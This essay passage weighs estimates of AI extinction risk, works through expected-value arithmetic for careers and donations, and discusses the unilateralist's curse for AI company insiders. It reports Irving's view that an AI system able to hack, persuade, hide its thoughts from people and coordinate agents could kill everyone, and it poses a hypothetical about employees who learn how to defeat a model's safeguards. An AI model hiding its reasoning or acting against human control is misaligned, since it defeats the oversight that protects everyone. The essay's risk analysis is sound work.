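Gold's complaint about made-up percentages therefore barely applies to Gowers. Ball's complaint about the industry doesn't fit him well either, because his main source was a book by two of the industry's fiercest critics. A better criticism is that his reading was one-sided. He says his essay became largely a reaction to Soares and Yudkowsky and repeats many of their arguments. A reply to an objection can also be wrong, and sceptics have developed several layers of argument too. Someone who copies his method should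 read the best sceptic with equal care and not treat Gowers's and Tsimerman's views as independent evidence.

Even so, outsiders have a good reason to form their own estimates. If everyone deferred, surveys would only repeat the same few opinions. People who heard the 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* most often said that it helped them feel able to think about the question themselves instead of deferring. A careful person can keep two estimates, one based on her own reading and another that also takes other people's views into account. She should report the first in a survey and act on the second.

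Geoffrey Irving, who is much better informed than Gowers, has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published two weeks before Gowers's essay, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says he is "not claiming precision". He uses the figure to show that several fundamental debates remain unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He wants to pause AI development now.

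Irving thinks an AI system would need only four types of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026). He considers these very close to what companies deliberately train for.

Unresolved debates do not by themselves imply even odds of extinction. Suppose extinction requires an AI system that can kill everyone, a motive for it to do so, and a failure by people to stop it. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is 12.5%. If there are instead three independent ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance of extinction is 87.5%. To use Irving's number, a reader needs to know how he thinks the debates combine.

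His estimate is still some evidence, because he has probably seen tests that the public has not. But AI safety leaders' estimates in February ranged from 5% to 95%, so an editor could have found someone with his views whichever side was right. Suppose 30% of people with a career like his would give an estimate of 50% or more if the concerned experts were right, and 20% would if the sceptics were right. His essay should then raise the weight a citizen gives the concerned experts from 10% to about 14%. His argument for a pause matters more than his estimate, because it holds even if the probability is far below 50%, provided a pause would reduce the danger.

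### What one person can change

A person choosing a career or a charity has to consider what her own effort would add. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, the expected number is 0.001 × 8.2 billion people, or 8.2 million lives.

The size of the danger limits how much anyone can reduce it. To lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the mathematicians would have to remove one part in 250 of a 25% risk if the concerned experts are right, but the entire risk if the sceptics are right. A commenter on the forum post *AI might kill everyone* guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in 10 million. Eliminating a risk that small would save only 820 lives in expectation.

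The figure of eight million lives is also for the whole effort, so each person who joins accounts for only a share of it. The table shows how that share might shrink. All the figures after the first line are illustrative.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Expected lives saved by one person |
|---|---|
| One person gets credit for the whole effort | 8,200,000 |
| 1,000 people share the work equally | 8,200 |
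| Later recruits add less than earlier ones | 4,100 |
| The next-best candidate would do the job 90% as well | 410 |
| The effort has a 10% chance of achieving the cut, and otherwise achieves nothing | 41 |

The third line assumes that the total reduction grows with the square root of the number of people, so the last recruit adds half the average. Someone with a rare skill in a neglected field would add more, while a job with many good applicants might be worth less than the table suggests.

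Even 41 lives would be a great deal for one career, but the work could also do harm. Research that makes AI systems easier to control also makes them easier to sell, and could speed up their release. A public warning might persuade a rival government that AI is a weapon worth racing for. If the work has a probability *q* of helping and otherwise does equal harm, its expected value is 41 × (2*q* − 1) lives. At 60% this is about 8 lives. If she can only say that *q* lies between 45% and 65%, the expected value ranges from a loss of about 4 lives to a gain of about 12. She then faces cluelessness on the scale of one career, because she can't tell whether the work would do more good than harm. Counting future generations would not resolve this, because it would multiply the possible harm as well as the benefit.

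The same uncertainty affects donations. A $1 billion programme that achieved the 0.1-point cut would cost about $122 per expected life saved. If an additional dollar does half as much as the average one and the programme has a 10% chance of success, the cost rises to about $2,400. If there is also a chance that the programme does equal harm instead of good, the cost is about $12,200 when *q*, the probability that it helps, is 60%, and about $4,900 when *q* is 75%. Estimates for the best malaria programmes are often around $5,000 per life, so a modest change in *q* can decide which donation looks better.

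*AI might kill everyone* encourages readers to donate or consider a high-impact career, although its author puts the chance of doom at only a few percent. The arithmetic supports the view that a risk of a few percent can justify either choice. It is harder to know whether a particular job or charity would reduce the danger, and whether someone else would do the same work anyway. It therefore makes sense to prefer work that is useful under several theories of the risk, such as building better safety tests, and to try it for a few months before giving up another career.

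### When an insider could act alone

Some people could have a large effect without anyone else's agreement. Suppose five employees of an AI company each learn how to defeat a model's safeguards. Any of them could publish the method to force the company to fix the flaw, but criminals would use it first, and publication would do 10 units of net harm. The employees don't know this, and they estimate the net benefit at −25, −17, −12, −6 and +10 units. Their average estimate, −10, is correct, but the most mistaken employee publishes the method because she thinks it would do 10 units of good.

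*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a general problem. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on her own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good. If each person has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 41% with five people and 88% with 20. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

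AI companies can face the same curse. If any of five companies could release a dangerous system, the one that thinks the danger is smallest will probably release it first, however worried the others are.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should talk to one another, defer to the group, or allow in their own reasoning for the unilateralist's curse (the more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will do so mistakenly). Voting is one way to defer. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful action as worth taking, the chance that it is taken is 41% when any one of them can act alone and 0.9% when a majority must agree.

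An insider who can't hold a vote can still consider why her colleagues haven't acted. Suppose the action is equally likely beforehand to be good or harmful, and each person judges correctly 70% of the time. If she thinks it is good and knows nothing about the others' opinions, she can be 70% confident. If four equally good judges have independently considered it and decided against it, her confidence should fall to about 7%. But she learns nothing from their inaction if they have never heard of the problem, or if they would have stayed silent anyway for fear of losing their jobs.

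Deferring to the group can also prevent good actions. Suppose revealing a hidden danger would be beneficial, but each of five employees has a 30% chance of recognising this. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody reveals it is 83%, but if they need a majority, it is 16%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting, and argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. These calculations don't show how often it does, because that depends on whether people more often overlook good reasons to act or good reasons not to.

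Colleagues may also share a bias. If all five own shares in the company, a majority vote against revealing the danger is weak evidence that silence is best. An insider can get a more independent opinion from a lawyer, a regulator or an outside safety evaluator, if the law allows her to share the information. She can also start with a step that is easier to undo, such as a confidential report that can become public later, because nobody can make a published attack method secret again.

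Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a less risky action, at least if he revealed only opinions and no dangerous methods. He warned of a "strong chance" that everyone could die soon if AI progress did not slow down, and said that his colleagues and bosses were frightened. Hubinger then publicly backed him, which is evidence that others at the company shared his fear, though they may have disagreed about whether to say so in public.
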